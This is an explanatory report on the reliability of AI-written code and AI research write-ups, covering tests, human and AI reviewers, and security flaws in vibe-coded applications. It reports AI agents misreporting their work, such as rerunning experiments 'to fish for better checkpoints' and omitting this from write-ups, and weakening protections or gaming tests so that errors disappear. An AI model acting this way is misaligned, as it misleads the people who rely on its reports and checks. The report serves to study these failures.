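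### When an AI reports on its own work

The best evidence from recent models concerns research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could discover a new way of training language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Epoch AI compared their results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for speed, and Fable 5 achieved none.

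The agents' write-ups gave a better impression. Both agents had struggled to make progress and had repeated almost identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score by luck. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Both agents' working notes showed that they had recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model with higher scores. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

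The write-ups also gave long descriptions of the new methods, which did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". Liang and colleagues call this paltering, using true statements to create a false impression. Paltering is harder to catch than a false statement because a reader who checks each sentence will find nothing wrong.

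The same problem may be common in other research by AI agents. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports on a study of 135 papers that AI agents produced. Researchers found integrity defects in 114 of them, or 84%, and none of the papers met all the criteria that scientists set. The study also showed that a reviewer who checks only the finished paper can miss a lot.

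Building a booking page is much easier than inventing a training method. An agent that has succeeded has less reason to exaggerate, and most of what the salon owner reads in the chat may well be accurate. She can also use its specific statements to decide what to test. If the summary mentions rounding to the nearest cent, she could try splitting a $100 charge into three parts.

Epoch AI's researchers could compare the write-ups with transcripts of what the agents had done, and they knew what a misleading experiment looks like. The salon owner can't check the AI's messages this way, including its answer if she asks whether it has tested the instalments. If it shows her the tests, she will still have to rely on the comments it has written beside them.

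## Relying on tests and reviewers

Suppose the AI does show the salon owner its tests, and they have all passed. An automated test is a short program that runs part of an application and checks the result. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on AI-written tests, divides a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, its output, and the "oracle", which determines whether the output is correct. The oracle is the difficult part because the right answer has to come from somewhere other than the program.

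Say the owner had asked for "10% off every fifth visit", and the AI wrote this function and a test for it:

```python
def discount(visit):
    if visit >= 5:
        return 10
    return 0

def test_discount():
    assert discount(4) == 0
    assert discount(5) == 10
    assert discount(6) == 10
```

The function takes the number of a customer's visit and returns the discount in percent. Each line that begins with "assert" is an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass. All three are true, so the test passes. But the owner wanted a discount on every fifth visit, and the function gives one on the fifth visit and every visit after it. A regular who comes 20 times for a $60 groom would get $96 off instead of $24.

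The AI misread the request and used the same misreading in both the function and its test. Correcting the function would make the test fail, because a sixth visit would no longer earn a discount. An agent that keeps working until every test passes might then put the mistake back.

A programmer who had never met the owner could easily approve both the function and the test. The owner could spot the mistake herself if someone put the last assertion into words: "On the sixth visit, the customer gets 10% off." But she may not have decided how to handle every case. If a customer books a fifth visit and doesn't turn up, she and her assistant might disagree about whether the next visit is the fifth or the sixth. Much research on testing assumes that every program has a single set of right answers. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls that assumption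 unreasonable because engineers and users can differ about what a program should do.

### Tests that repeat the code's mistakes

Coding agents often write the code first and then write tests while they can see that code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) compared tests that AI models wrote after faulty code with tests that they wrote independently of it. The tests written after faulty code had a fault detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than the rate for the independent tests.

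*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) describes a similar comparison, in which models wrote tests from either a buggy program or its corrected version. When given the buggy program, they wrote many more tests in which the buggy behavior counted as correct. Only about 3% of their tests exposed the bug by failing on the buggy program and passing on the corrected one. This low percentage is less serious than it seems because most tests of any program cover parts that work, and one good test is enough to expose a bug.

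An AI may also report its tests' coverage, the share of the code that runs during testing. The three assertions about the discount run every line of the function, so their coverage is 100%. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that when models write tests from buggy code, coverage is only weakly related to how many bugs the tests find. Giving the model a plain-language description of what the program should do helps somewhat, but in the salon's case the AI had such a description and misread it. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) concludes that people still have to confirm the expected results.

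Some tests pass whether or not the code is right. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes in which coding agents tried to make slow software faster. Only one change in nine included a test of speed or another aspect of performance. In most of the changes that projects accepted, the added tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them gave no evidence that the change had worked. A programmer can check for this by running a new test on the old version, where it should fail.

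Passing some tests is better evidence that software works than passing others. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) analyses 893 attempts by an agent to repair existing software. The agent's repair was correct 72% of the time if it had just passed the project's own most relevant tests, but 60% of the time if it had passed only a script the agent had written itself. "Correct" here means that the repair passed a further set of tests that the agent couldn't see. The agent used Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, and stronger models would probably do better.

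Even so, a project is usually better off with tests. Once somebody has confirmed that the expected results are right, the tests can run in seconds after every change. If the owner later asks for gift vouchers and the AI breaks the discount while adding them, a test will reveal it without her having to try five visits again. Tests are good at detecting when an application stops doing what it did before, but they can show that it does what the owner wants only if someone who knows what she wants has checked them.

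### Can programmers tell a right test from a wrong one?

An application may have thousands of lines of code, so some researchers have proposed that programmers review assertions about the code's results instead of the code itself. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether programmers can judge such assertions correctly. They recruited 86 people who could read Python, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each person saw ten short functions, each with a description of its purpose and an AI-written assertion about its result, and judged whether the assertion was correct. The participants could assume that the functions worked.

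Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 in both cases, and it was no lower when they were wrong. The gap was widest for a function that lists the values two lists share, without repeats. Its incorrect assertion was wrong only when one of the lists contained the same value twice. 10% of those who saw it noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function recognised it as correct.

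People who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for people who accepted one. Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other developers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. Those who thought an assertion was wrong usually worked through a specific example that would break it, which takes time. When the developers relied at least partly on intuition, 7 of their 12 answers were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. This doesn't prove that intuition caused the mistakes, because they may have fallen back on it when an assertion was hard.

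Some assertions came with an AI-written comment that explained them. Comments that exactly matched the assertion did not reliably improve people's accuracy. Comments that left out part of what the assertion checked made people less accurate than the exact comments did, and more confident than they were with no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99). The marketing workers in Virk and Liu's study had the same trouble with incomplete explanations.

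Suppose an AI writes 100 assertions, of which 80 are correct, and reviewers judge them as accurately as these participants did. They accept 59 of the 80 correct assertions and 10 of the 20 incorrect ones. About 85% of the assertions they accept are correct, up from 80% without review. They also reject 21 correct assertions, about twice as many as the incorrect ones they catch.

The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models would make fewer mistakes. If 95% of the assertions were correct, the same reviewers would raise that share only to 96.5%. They might do worse than that, because about half the assertions in the experiment were incorrect, and reviewers who rarely come across a mistake have less reason to look for one.

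### Attention when mistakes are rare

Automation bias means accepting what an automated system offers without adequate checking. Psychologists studied it in pilots and other people who monitor machines long before AI wrote code. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task. Some also had a computer aid that usually prompted them when something needed their attention. When the aid failed to prompt them, these students missed 41% of the events, although the gauges were accurate. Students without the aid missed 3%. Most students with the aid also followed its advice when the gauges showed it was wrong.

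People are less likely to notice failures when they have other tasks to do. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found in 1993 that people doing two other tasks caught only about a third of an automated system's failures if its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths if its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was monitoring caught nearly all of them. The salon owner, who reads the AI's messages between grooming appointments, works under the least favourable of these conditions.

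People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task they modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who almost never find anything learn to stop looking sooner, which is partly reasonable because a longer search would usually have found nothing.

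A more reliable system isn't necessarily more dangerous, because people can miss a larger share of its faults but fewer faults in total. In 1,000 of Wolfe's pictures, people would miss 35 of 500 tools (7%) if every second picture contained one, but 3 of 10 (30%) if one picture in a hundred did.

The same reasoning applies to code review. Kaufman's participants accepted 51% of the incorrect assertions. If a better model made half as many mistakes, fewer would get through even if reviewers approved everything without reading it. Reviewers becoming less careful can cancel out an improvement in the AI only if they were catching a good share of the mistakes before.

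This reply holds only if the amount of code stays the same. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites research on 806 open-source projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor. They added 281% more lines of code in the first month, though the increase faded after two months. At nearly four times the volume, mistakes per line would have to fall to about a quarter of the earlier rate to keep the total number of mistakes constant. People may also use a more reliable system for work in which each mistake does more harm.

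Nobody has shown how strongly these effects apply to AI-written code. A student who looked at the right gauge could see the problem at once, whereas many of Kaufman's participants looked at a wrong assertion and didn't recognise it. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may be inclined to accept what an AI produces, or that it may be harder to see that a logical statement is wrong than to confirm that one is right. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because it had no comparison group that believed a person had written the assertions.

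### How experienced developers keep control

Many professionals try to avoid judging a large amount of finished code at once. Between August and October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 developers work with coding agents and surveyed another 99 (*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, 2025). All had at least three years of professional experience.

Eleven of the 13 participants were planning or building something, and all of them kept control of the design. They wrote the plan themselves, revised the AI's draft or had the AI polish their own. One gave the agent a long plan and told it to "do just step 1". The nine who were working in their own field reviewed every change the agent made. They compared old and new lines, ran tests and tried the application by hand. In the survey, developers said they had to modify the AI's code about half the time, on average.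 They found agents suitable for straightforward, well-described tasks but not for complex ones.

Three of the 13 were working in an unfamiliar field, let the agent lead, and did not necessarily read its code. This comes close to vibe coding, despite the paper's title. But they watched the agent's decisions closely, and two of them refused to let it install extra software packages. The salon owner could approve or refuse a package just as easily, but she wouldn't know which ones to question.

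Huang and colleagues did not measure whether this control led to better software. The developers they observed may also have been more careful than usual during the 45 minutes. Their survey went to people active in AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In Fawzy and colleagues' survey, fewer than half the professionals said they always checked AI-written code before using it.

### Code that passes its tests and code that professionals would accept

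Maintainers decide which changes an open-source project includes. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Most had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems that users reported in open-source software. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change.

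The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency. That inconsistency was considerable, as they approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. Competent reviewers can disagree about whether a change is good enough, and the same reviewer can judge it differently on another day.

Some of the rejected AI changes didn't solve the reported problem or broke something else. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which might not matter to the salon owner, at least until she wants to change the code. So the software would have failed its users less often than the rejections suggest, but the tests did miss some real failures.

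METR points out that the agents had only one attempt and got no feedback, while human developers normally revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the proportion is probably lower now. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a more recent benchmark, for which more than 20 maintainers defined what they would accept in their own projects. Each task took over a week of work to prepare. Even the most capable models struggled with the benchmark when Cognition, which sells a coding agent, launched it in June 2026.

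Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a version of a benchmark that combines hidden tests with a list of the maintainers' criteria. A change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. An attempt also scores zero if the agent looked up a source that contained the solution. This rule exists because agents sometimes satisfy a test without doing the task. An agent could make the salon's discount test pass by writing a function that returns the expected numbers for visits four, five and six and nothing useful for any other visit. It could also delete the assertion that fails. Either way, the owner would see a report that all tests had passed.

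### What AI reviewers catch

Human review is slow, so many teams have a second AI examine the code. Shen and colleagues had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Every change had passed its original tests. The researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, based on stricter tests and a recheck of each verdict. The models could read the whole project and run their own tests. The researchers also varied the effort setting, which controls how much work a model does before it answers.

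| Reviewer and effort | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 of 55 (47%) | 2 of 35 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 | 0.8 cents |

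For 12 cents, Opus caught more than half of the mistakes that the original tests had missed, and it rarely rejected a correct change. About one in six AI-written Django changes that pass the original tests is wrong. At that rate, 83% of changes are correct before the review, compared with 91% of those that Opus accepts at high effort. This is a worthwhile improvement, but nearly one accepted change in ten is still wrong.

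At low effort, Opus approved 18 changes without reasoning first, and six of them were wrong. No model rejected a change without reasoning. Kaufman's participants similarly accepted incorrect assertions faster than they caught them.

The reviewers may have done better than the table suggests. When Shen and colleagues had an AI compare the stricter tests with the original problem reports, it judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the report did not require what the test checked. Without those 32, the sample is too small to show that more effort helps. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes the same weakness in other benchmarks. Developers often write a test for one particular solution, so it can fail an equally good alternative. Measuring how good a reviewer is therefore also depends on who decides the right answer. Two of the three researchers work for Trust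 My Bot, whose software relies on AI review, so they had little reason to make the reviewers look bad.

### False alarms and harmful corrections

Other evidence on false alarms is much less favourable. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers* (2026) reports that AI models often misclassify correct code as failing its requirements. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful* (2026), Lin, Liang and colleagues studied how developers responded to CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer. Of 31,073 comments that drew a reply, developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, and the rest led to discussion. Many of the rejected comments were wrong, redundant or outside the purpose of the change.

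Developers replied to fewer than one CodeRabbit comment in ten. The true acceptance rate could be higher or lower, because they may have followed many good suggestions without replying and written back mainly to object, or ignored many bad ones. The comments also date from before October 2025. In a different comparison, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers'. Shen's reviewers probably raised fewer false alarms partly because they were newer models, and partly because they were instructed to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a defect that mattered, not for remarks about style or security.

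A developer who gets a mistaken review comment loses a few minutes, but the salon owner can't tell it is wrong. She will probably ask the AI to fix the supposed problem, and the fix may break something that worked. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, using 116 programming problems. One AI wrote a solution, then a second AI reviewed it without running it and submitted a final version.

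| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Solutions repaired | Solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Review helped a great deal when the first draft was often wrong, but a second opinion from another company's AI isn't automatically an improvement. Opus's drafts had only ten mistakes, and GPT-5.5 replaced more working solutions than faulty ones when it reviewed them. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the set-up encouraged this, because the reviewer always had to hand in a complete program and never had to decide first whether the draft needed changing. A reviewer that could run the code might also have noticed that its own version was worse.

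### Mistakes that reviewers share

A second reviewer is most useful if it misses different errors from the first. If two reviewers each independently miss 45% of the errors, about 20% will get past both. If they miss the same errors, 45% will.

AI models share mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors. The questions were mostly multiple-choice, where two models can also agree on a wrong answer by chance, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to code review.

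Song's own experiment used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 errors planted in them. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh conversation, together found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But that was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Song also acknowledges that the records of the same-model reviews are poorly documented. Moving the review to a fresh conversation, where the AI could no longer see how it had produced the work, made no significant difference on its own.

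Estimates of how much AI reviewers catch vary widely with the test. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites one benchmark in which individual tools found 20% to 32% of the problems in code, and another in which the best tool found over 70%. The paper itself studies the files of written instructions that developers give to coding agents. On these files, three AI reviewers raised at most 3.9% of the valid concerns that human reviewers had raised. They did best at noticing out-of-date instructions, which they could check against the project's files, and missed most of the concerns that depended on developers' unwritten knowledge.

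The meaning of "every fifth visit" is that kind of knowledge. An AI reviewer that sees only the discount function and its test will find that they agree. If it also sees the owner's request, it may notice the mistake, or it may misread the request the same way the first AI did.

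## Security flaws that ordinary use does not reveal

When the salon's application discounts the wrong visit, the mistake eventually appears as a wrong number on somebody's bill. A security flaw may never show up at all. The application can do everything the owner asked for, including booking appointments and sending correct invoices, and still send the whole customer list to a stranger who requests it.

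She is unlikely to find such a flaw by trying the application, because she tries the things it should do. To find it, she would have to try things that nobody should be able to do and check that they fail. Her request mentioned none of these, and there are far more of them than things the application should do. If the salon has 900 customers and each should see only their own record, 900 combinations of customer and record should work and 809,100 should not.

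### A database that answers strangers

The salon's page runs on each customer's phone or computer, while the database of everyone's bookings runs on a hosting company's machines. In many AI-built applications, the page sends requests directly to a database at a hosting service called Supabase. Each request includes a key that identifies the salon's project. Anyone who opens the page can find this key, as Supabase intended.

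This is safe as long as the database itself checks which rows each visitor may see. Programmers call this row-level security. A rule for the salon's bookings might look like this:

```sql
create policy "Customers read their own bookings"
on bookings for select
using (customer_id = auth.uid());
```

The last line compares the customer on each booking with the logged-in user. The database returns only the rows where the two match.

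If the AI never sets up row-level security, the page can look just as private. When a customer logs in, the page requests and shows only that customer's bookings. But the request comes from the customer's device, and somebody with the right knowledge can send a different one that returns other customers' bookings.

| Request | Without row-level security | With the rule above |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's page asks for Ana's bookings | Ana's 3 bookings | Ana's 3 bookings |
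| Ana asks for everybody's bookings | All 2,000 bookings | Ana's 3 bookings |
| A stranger who hasn't logged in asks for everybody's bookings | All 2,000 bookings | Nothing |

In an ordinary trial, the owner sees only what happens in the top row, where the rule makes no difference.

*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes how Palmer found this flaw in March 2025 in Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into websites. Anyone could read the email addresses of about 500 users. Palmer and a colleague then wrote a program to check the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. It found databases with inadequate access rules behind 170 of them (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services that the makers had connected.

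The true share may have been higher, because the program looked only at home pages and never logged in. But some tables, such as a shop's list of products, should be public, and Palmer doesn't say how many of the 170 projects exposed something private. The showcase also wasn't a random sample of Lovable projects. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor, but an engineer at Palantir independently found and publicised the same problem in April.

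Strangers could sometimes change data as well as read it. When Palmer tested Linkable again in May, the site accepted a new record marked as paid, although nobody had paid.

By then Lovable had introduced a security scan. According to Palmer, this first version checked only whether a table had any rule, not whether the rule was right. If the last line of the salon's rule were `using (true)`, the condition would always be met and anyone could read every booking, but the table would still pass the scan because it had a rule. An owner who saw her application pass would have trusted it more, even though its data was no better protected.

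Palmer published the flaw at the end of May as CVE-2025-48757, its number in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the US government's record of the flaw, labels it "Disputed" on the grounds that every Lovable customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. The dispute is therefore about who is responsible, not whether strangers could read the data. Lovable's position is consistent with its terms of service, but it makes the salon owner responsible for a rule she has probably never heard of.

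### The Moltbook exposure

Moltbook, a much better-known site, turned out to have the same gap in January 2026. It is a social network where AI agents post and chat, and its founder said he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. The site impressed many people, including Karpathy, who had coined the term "vibe coding" a year earlier.

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, browsed Moltbook like ordinary users and within minutes found that they could read and change the whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations among the exposed data. A stranger with an agent's token could have posted as that agent. Some of the private messages contained keys to OpenAI accounts, so the flaw put those accounts at risk too.

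Wiz traced the problem to a single configuration setting. Moltbook's team closed the gaps within three hours of the first detailed report, after four rounds of fixes. When the team blocked access to the most sensitive tables, Wiz found that strangers could still edit any post, and then found more exposed tables. Wiz sells security products and benefits from the publicity, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently discovered the same misconfiguration.

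The repair shows that such a flaw can be fixed quickly once somebody knows about it. After each fix, specialists told Moltbook's founder what was still exposed. Without that help, a salon owner who asked her AI to "fix the database security" might stop after the first fix, because her application would look the same after each one.

### Applications that anyone could open

Sometimes a stranger needs only the application's address, not an unusual request. In May 2026 the Israeli security company Red Access reported finding many such applications. According to PPC Land (2026), which retells a WIRED report, the researchers searched Google and Bing for pages on the web domains of Lovable, Replit, Base44 and the hosting company Netlify.

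Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports 380,000 publicly accessible items, of which about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. But The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026), which introduces Red Access's own report, says that about 5,000 looked corporate and more than 2,000 of those contained sensitive data. PPC Land and TechTarget also give about 2,000, so the lower figure seems more likely to be right.

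That is about half a percent of the 380,000, but it isn't a failure rate for vibe-coded applications, because many of the items were presumably public on purpose and the search missed applications on makers' own domains. Dor Zvi, who runs Red Access, thinks those domains probably have thousands more exposed applications.

The exposed material included summaries of doctor-patient conversations at a hospital, a school's student data, and a couple's hotel and dinner reservations for a trip to Belgium. Axios independently confirmed that several applications were open, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. But WIRED could not be certain that the data it saw was real, because an open page may contain invented test data. Red Access says it contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen applications, who confirmed that real data had been exposed.

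The platforms mostly replied that their customers had chosen the access settings. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told Axios that users choose whether an application is public or private and can change this with one click. Lovable said that an application's configuration is "ultimately the creator's responsibility". Base44 said that turning off its access controls takes a deliberate action, and that the owners of two of the applications had made them public on purpose. Lovable and Base44 also complained that Red Access had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate. Red Access responded by showing WIRED anonymised messages in which Base44 users thanked it for warning them. Netlify did not reply.

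Red Access's researchers said that some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed the setting, so a maker could expose a customer list without deciding to. If applications are private by default, as Base44's reply implies they are on its platform, somebody must have switched the protection off for one to be exposed. The published accounts don't say which platforms had which default.

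Zvi compares the problem to Amazon's online storage, where confusing default settings once contributed to leaks at companies including Verizon. One customer may simply have made a mistake, but when thousands make the same one, the default is probably part of the cause.

This is also one of the few security problems that the salon owner could see for herself. If she opens her weekly bookings page on a phone that has never logged in and the bookings appear, anyone with the address can read them. She would not normally try this, because she is already logged in on her own device.

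### An audit of 200 published applications

These discoveries can't show how common security flaws are, because the researchers searched for failures. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) offers a better estimate, based on an audit of a random sample of published applications.

The researchers searched GitHub for traces left by Lovable and by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found 74,800 projects. Removing tutorials, very small projects and others that seemed unlikely to be in real use left 38,078. They then kept only projects in which an AI had made the first version and at least 90% of both the later changes and the lines of code. That left 9,041 applications, 96% of them web applications. The typical one had about 8,000 lines of code and took just over eight days from first change to last. The researchers found 984 web applications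 that were online and picked 200 of them at random.

Two coding agents, each using two different sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 warnings, many of them duplicates. Deng and colleagues merged the duplicates and removed flaws that an AI had not introduced, which left 2,125. Another AI agent tried to confirm each one, partly by sending harmless test requests to the live site. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed the flaws that passed this check and kept the 1,186 that both thought an attacker could exploit.

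False alarms made up 44% of the distinct warnings, and a salon owner who ran an AI audit herself could expect a good number of them too.

To check for missed flaws, the researchers had two outside experts audit 20 of the applications without seeing the results. The experts found nothing new, but as with the owner's 20 clean invoices, the miss rate could still be up to about 15%. On a practice application with a published list of flaws, the method found 95.7% of them.

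Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error gives a range of about 86% to 94%. The typical vulnerable application had six flaws. Deng and colleagues rated 65.77% of all flaws as critical or high in severity and 9.36% as low.

Broken access control, the category that includes missing row-level rules, affected 64% of applications. Injection flaws, where an application treats text typed by a visitor as a command or as part of the page, affected 54%. Just over half had faulty or missing login checks. One live application, for a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information.

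Smaller applications had fewer flaws. The 15 with up to 5,000 lines of code averaged 2.1 each, while the 24 with more than 20,000 lines averaged 12.4. This is mildly reassuring for someone with a simple booking page, but one flaw can expose every customer's data.

The 91% applies only to applications like the 200 in the sample, which all had publicly available code. Many people who use Lovable never put their code on GitHub. Those who do may know more about programming than the salon owner, or may care less about a project they are happy to share. Deng and colleagues analysed the Claude Code and Lovable projects separately and found similarly high rates in both, but they didn't study the other platforms. A high share of AI-written code also doesn't prove that nobody read it.

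The audit also cannot show that people would have written safer applications, because it included no matched group of human-written ones. Deng and colleagues include industry figures in which only 3.74% of applications have broken access control, but they warn against a direct comparison because the two sets of figures come from different kinds of applications and different methods. Four AI audits followed by expert review might also find many flaws in a small hand-written booking page. The comparison matters less to the owner's customers, because a flaw that lets strangers read their phone numbers does the same harm whoever wrote the code.

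### Where the flaws came from

For each flaw, two of the researchers read the code, its comments and its change history to work out how the flaw got there. They identified eight causes in three groups.

| Group | What happened | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The AI added a protection in one place but not everywhere it was needed | 110 |
| Memory | The AI left a security task for later and never returned to it | 50 |
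| Objective | The AI designed something to work in a demonstration, not to be safe | 174 |
| Objective | The AI removed or weakened a protection to make an error go away | 100 |
| Knowledge | The AI left out a protection that nobody had asked for | 658 |
| Knowledge | The application relied on the user to take a security step | 72 |
| Knowledge | The AI relied on something that doesn't exist, such as an invented command | 13 |
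| Knowledge | The AI followed an instruction that was itself unsafe | 9 |

Memory defects occur when the AI loses track of a security requirement as the project grows. In one application, it added a check on who was making each request in a new part of the code, but left 11 older functions without that check. In another, the login code contained a note to add password checking later. Until then, the application would "just log them in", and it went online that way. Its maker could have logged in with the right password and concluded that the login worked, without trying a wrong password, which would have exposed the flaw.

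With objective defects, the AI gets the application working at the expense of safety. One AI handled a login error by adding a bypass, with a fixed user name and password written into the code. Vibe coding makes this kind of flaw especially likely to survive, because the maker judges the result by whether the error has gone. Suppose the salon owner complains that customers can't see their bookings. The AI could correct the rule that is blocking them, or it could let everyone see all the bookings. Either change would let customers see their bookings again, so the problem would look fixed to her.

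Knowledge defects account for 63% of the flaws. In nearly all of these, the AI left out a protection that the request hadn't mentioned. The term is a little misleading, because the AI may have the knowledge that applications should store passwords in scrambled form, yet not do it unless asked. In other cases, the AI's design depended on knowledge that the user lacked. One application saved backups of its database as ordinary files, which the user needed to keep out of the public copy of the code. The user published them, exposing email addresses and scrambled passwords.

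The numbers are approximate because the researchers had to infer causes from what remained in the project. They could count an unsafe instruction only if somebody had left a record of it, so there were probably more than the nine they found. But the two researchers' labels agreed closely before they discussed them, which suggests that the categories are reasonably clear.

### What made the flaws less likely

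To find out what might prevent such flaws, Deng and colleagues chose 70 of them and restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared. They then asked an AI agent for the same feature and checked whether the same or a similar flaw came back. The standard version used GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-level OpenAI model, and a short request of the kind a non-expert might write. Each of the other versions changed one thing. They ran every version three times per flaw, for 210 runs per version.

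| Version | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Standard | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has extra security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request adds that the code should be well structured | 22.9% |
| Request tells the AI to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Request includes detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

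Telling the AI that the code should be ready for production more than halved the rate at which flaws returned. The salon owner could add that to her request without knowing anything about security. Asking the AI to review its own changes made little difference. The stronger model did no better than the mid-level one, but the weaker model did clearly worse.

Detailed technical instructions nearly doubled the rate. The agents' records suggest that they followed these instructions more literally and used less of their own judgement about security. Deng and colleagues therefore advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand.

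The experiment doesn't show that newer models have removed three-quarters of the flaws. The researchers selected flaws that had already happened once, and some were probably chance errors that even the original AI wouldn't often have repeated. When an agent handled the same request three times, its results differed in 22% of cases. The researchers also looked only for the original flaw or a similar one, so they would have missed a different flaw that an agent introduced.

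Even the best result leaves substantial risk in a whole application. Suppose an application has six places where the AI could introduce a flaw, with an independent 11% chance at each. The chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.89⁶, or about 50%. At the standard rate of 25.7%, it would be about 83%. These are only rough illustrations because the chances may not be independent: an agent that is careful in one place may well be careful in others.

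Deng and colleagues also read the agents' records for the 434 runs in which a flaw had returned. In 90 of them, the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but still delivered insecure code, often with a warning, a code comment or a recommendation. The salon owner might see a warning in the chat, but she won't see one that is only in the code.

### Function and security scored separately

An audit shows what happened in real projects, whose makers asked for different things and used different tools, while a benchmark gives every AI the same tasks. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks drawn from the history of open-source projects. Each task is based on a feature that human programmers added with a security flaw, which they later fixed. Zhao and colleagues removed the feature and asked an AI agent to write it again. They then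 ran one set of tests to check whether the feature worked and another, hidden from the agent, to check whether it was secure.

The best combination of agent and model tested, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. Nearly four in five of the working solutions therefore had a security flaw. A user who tried the new feature would have accepted almost all of these flawed solutions.

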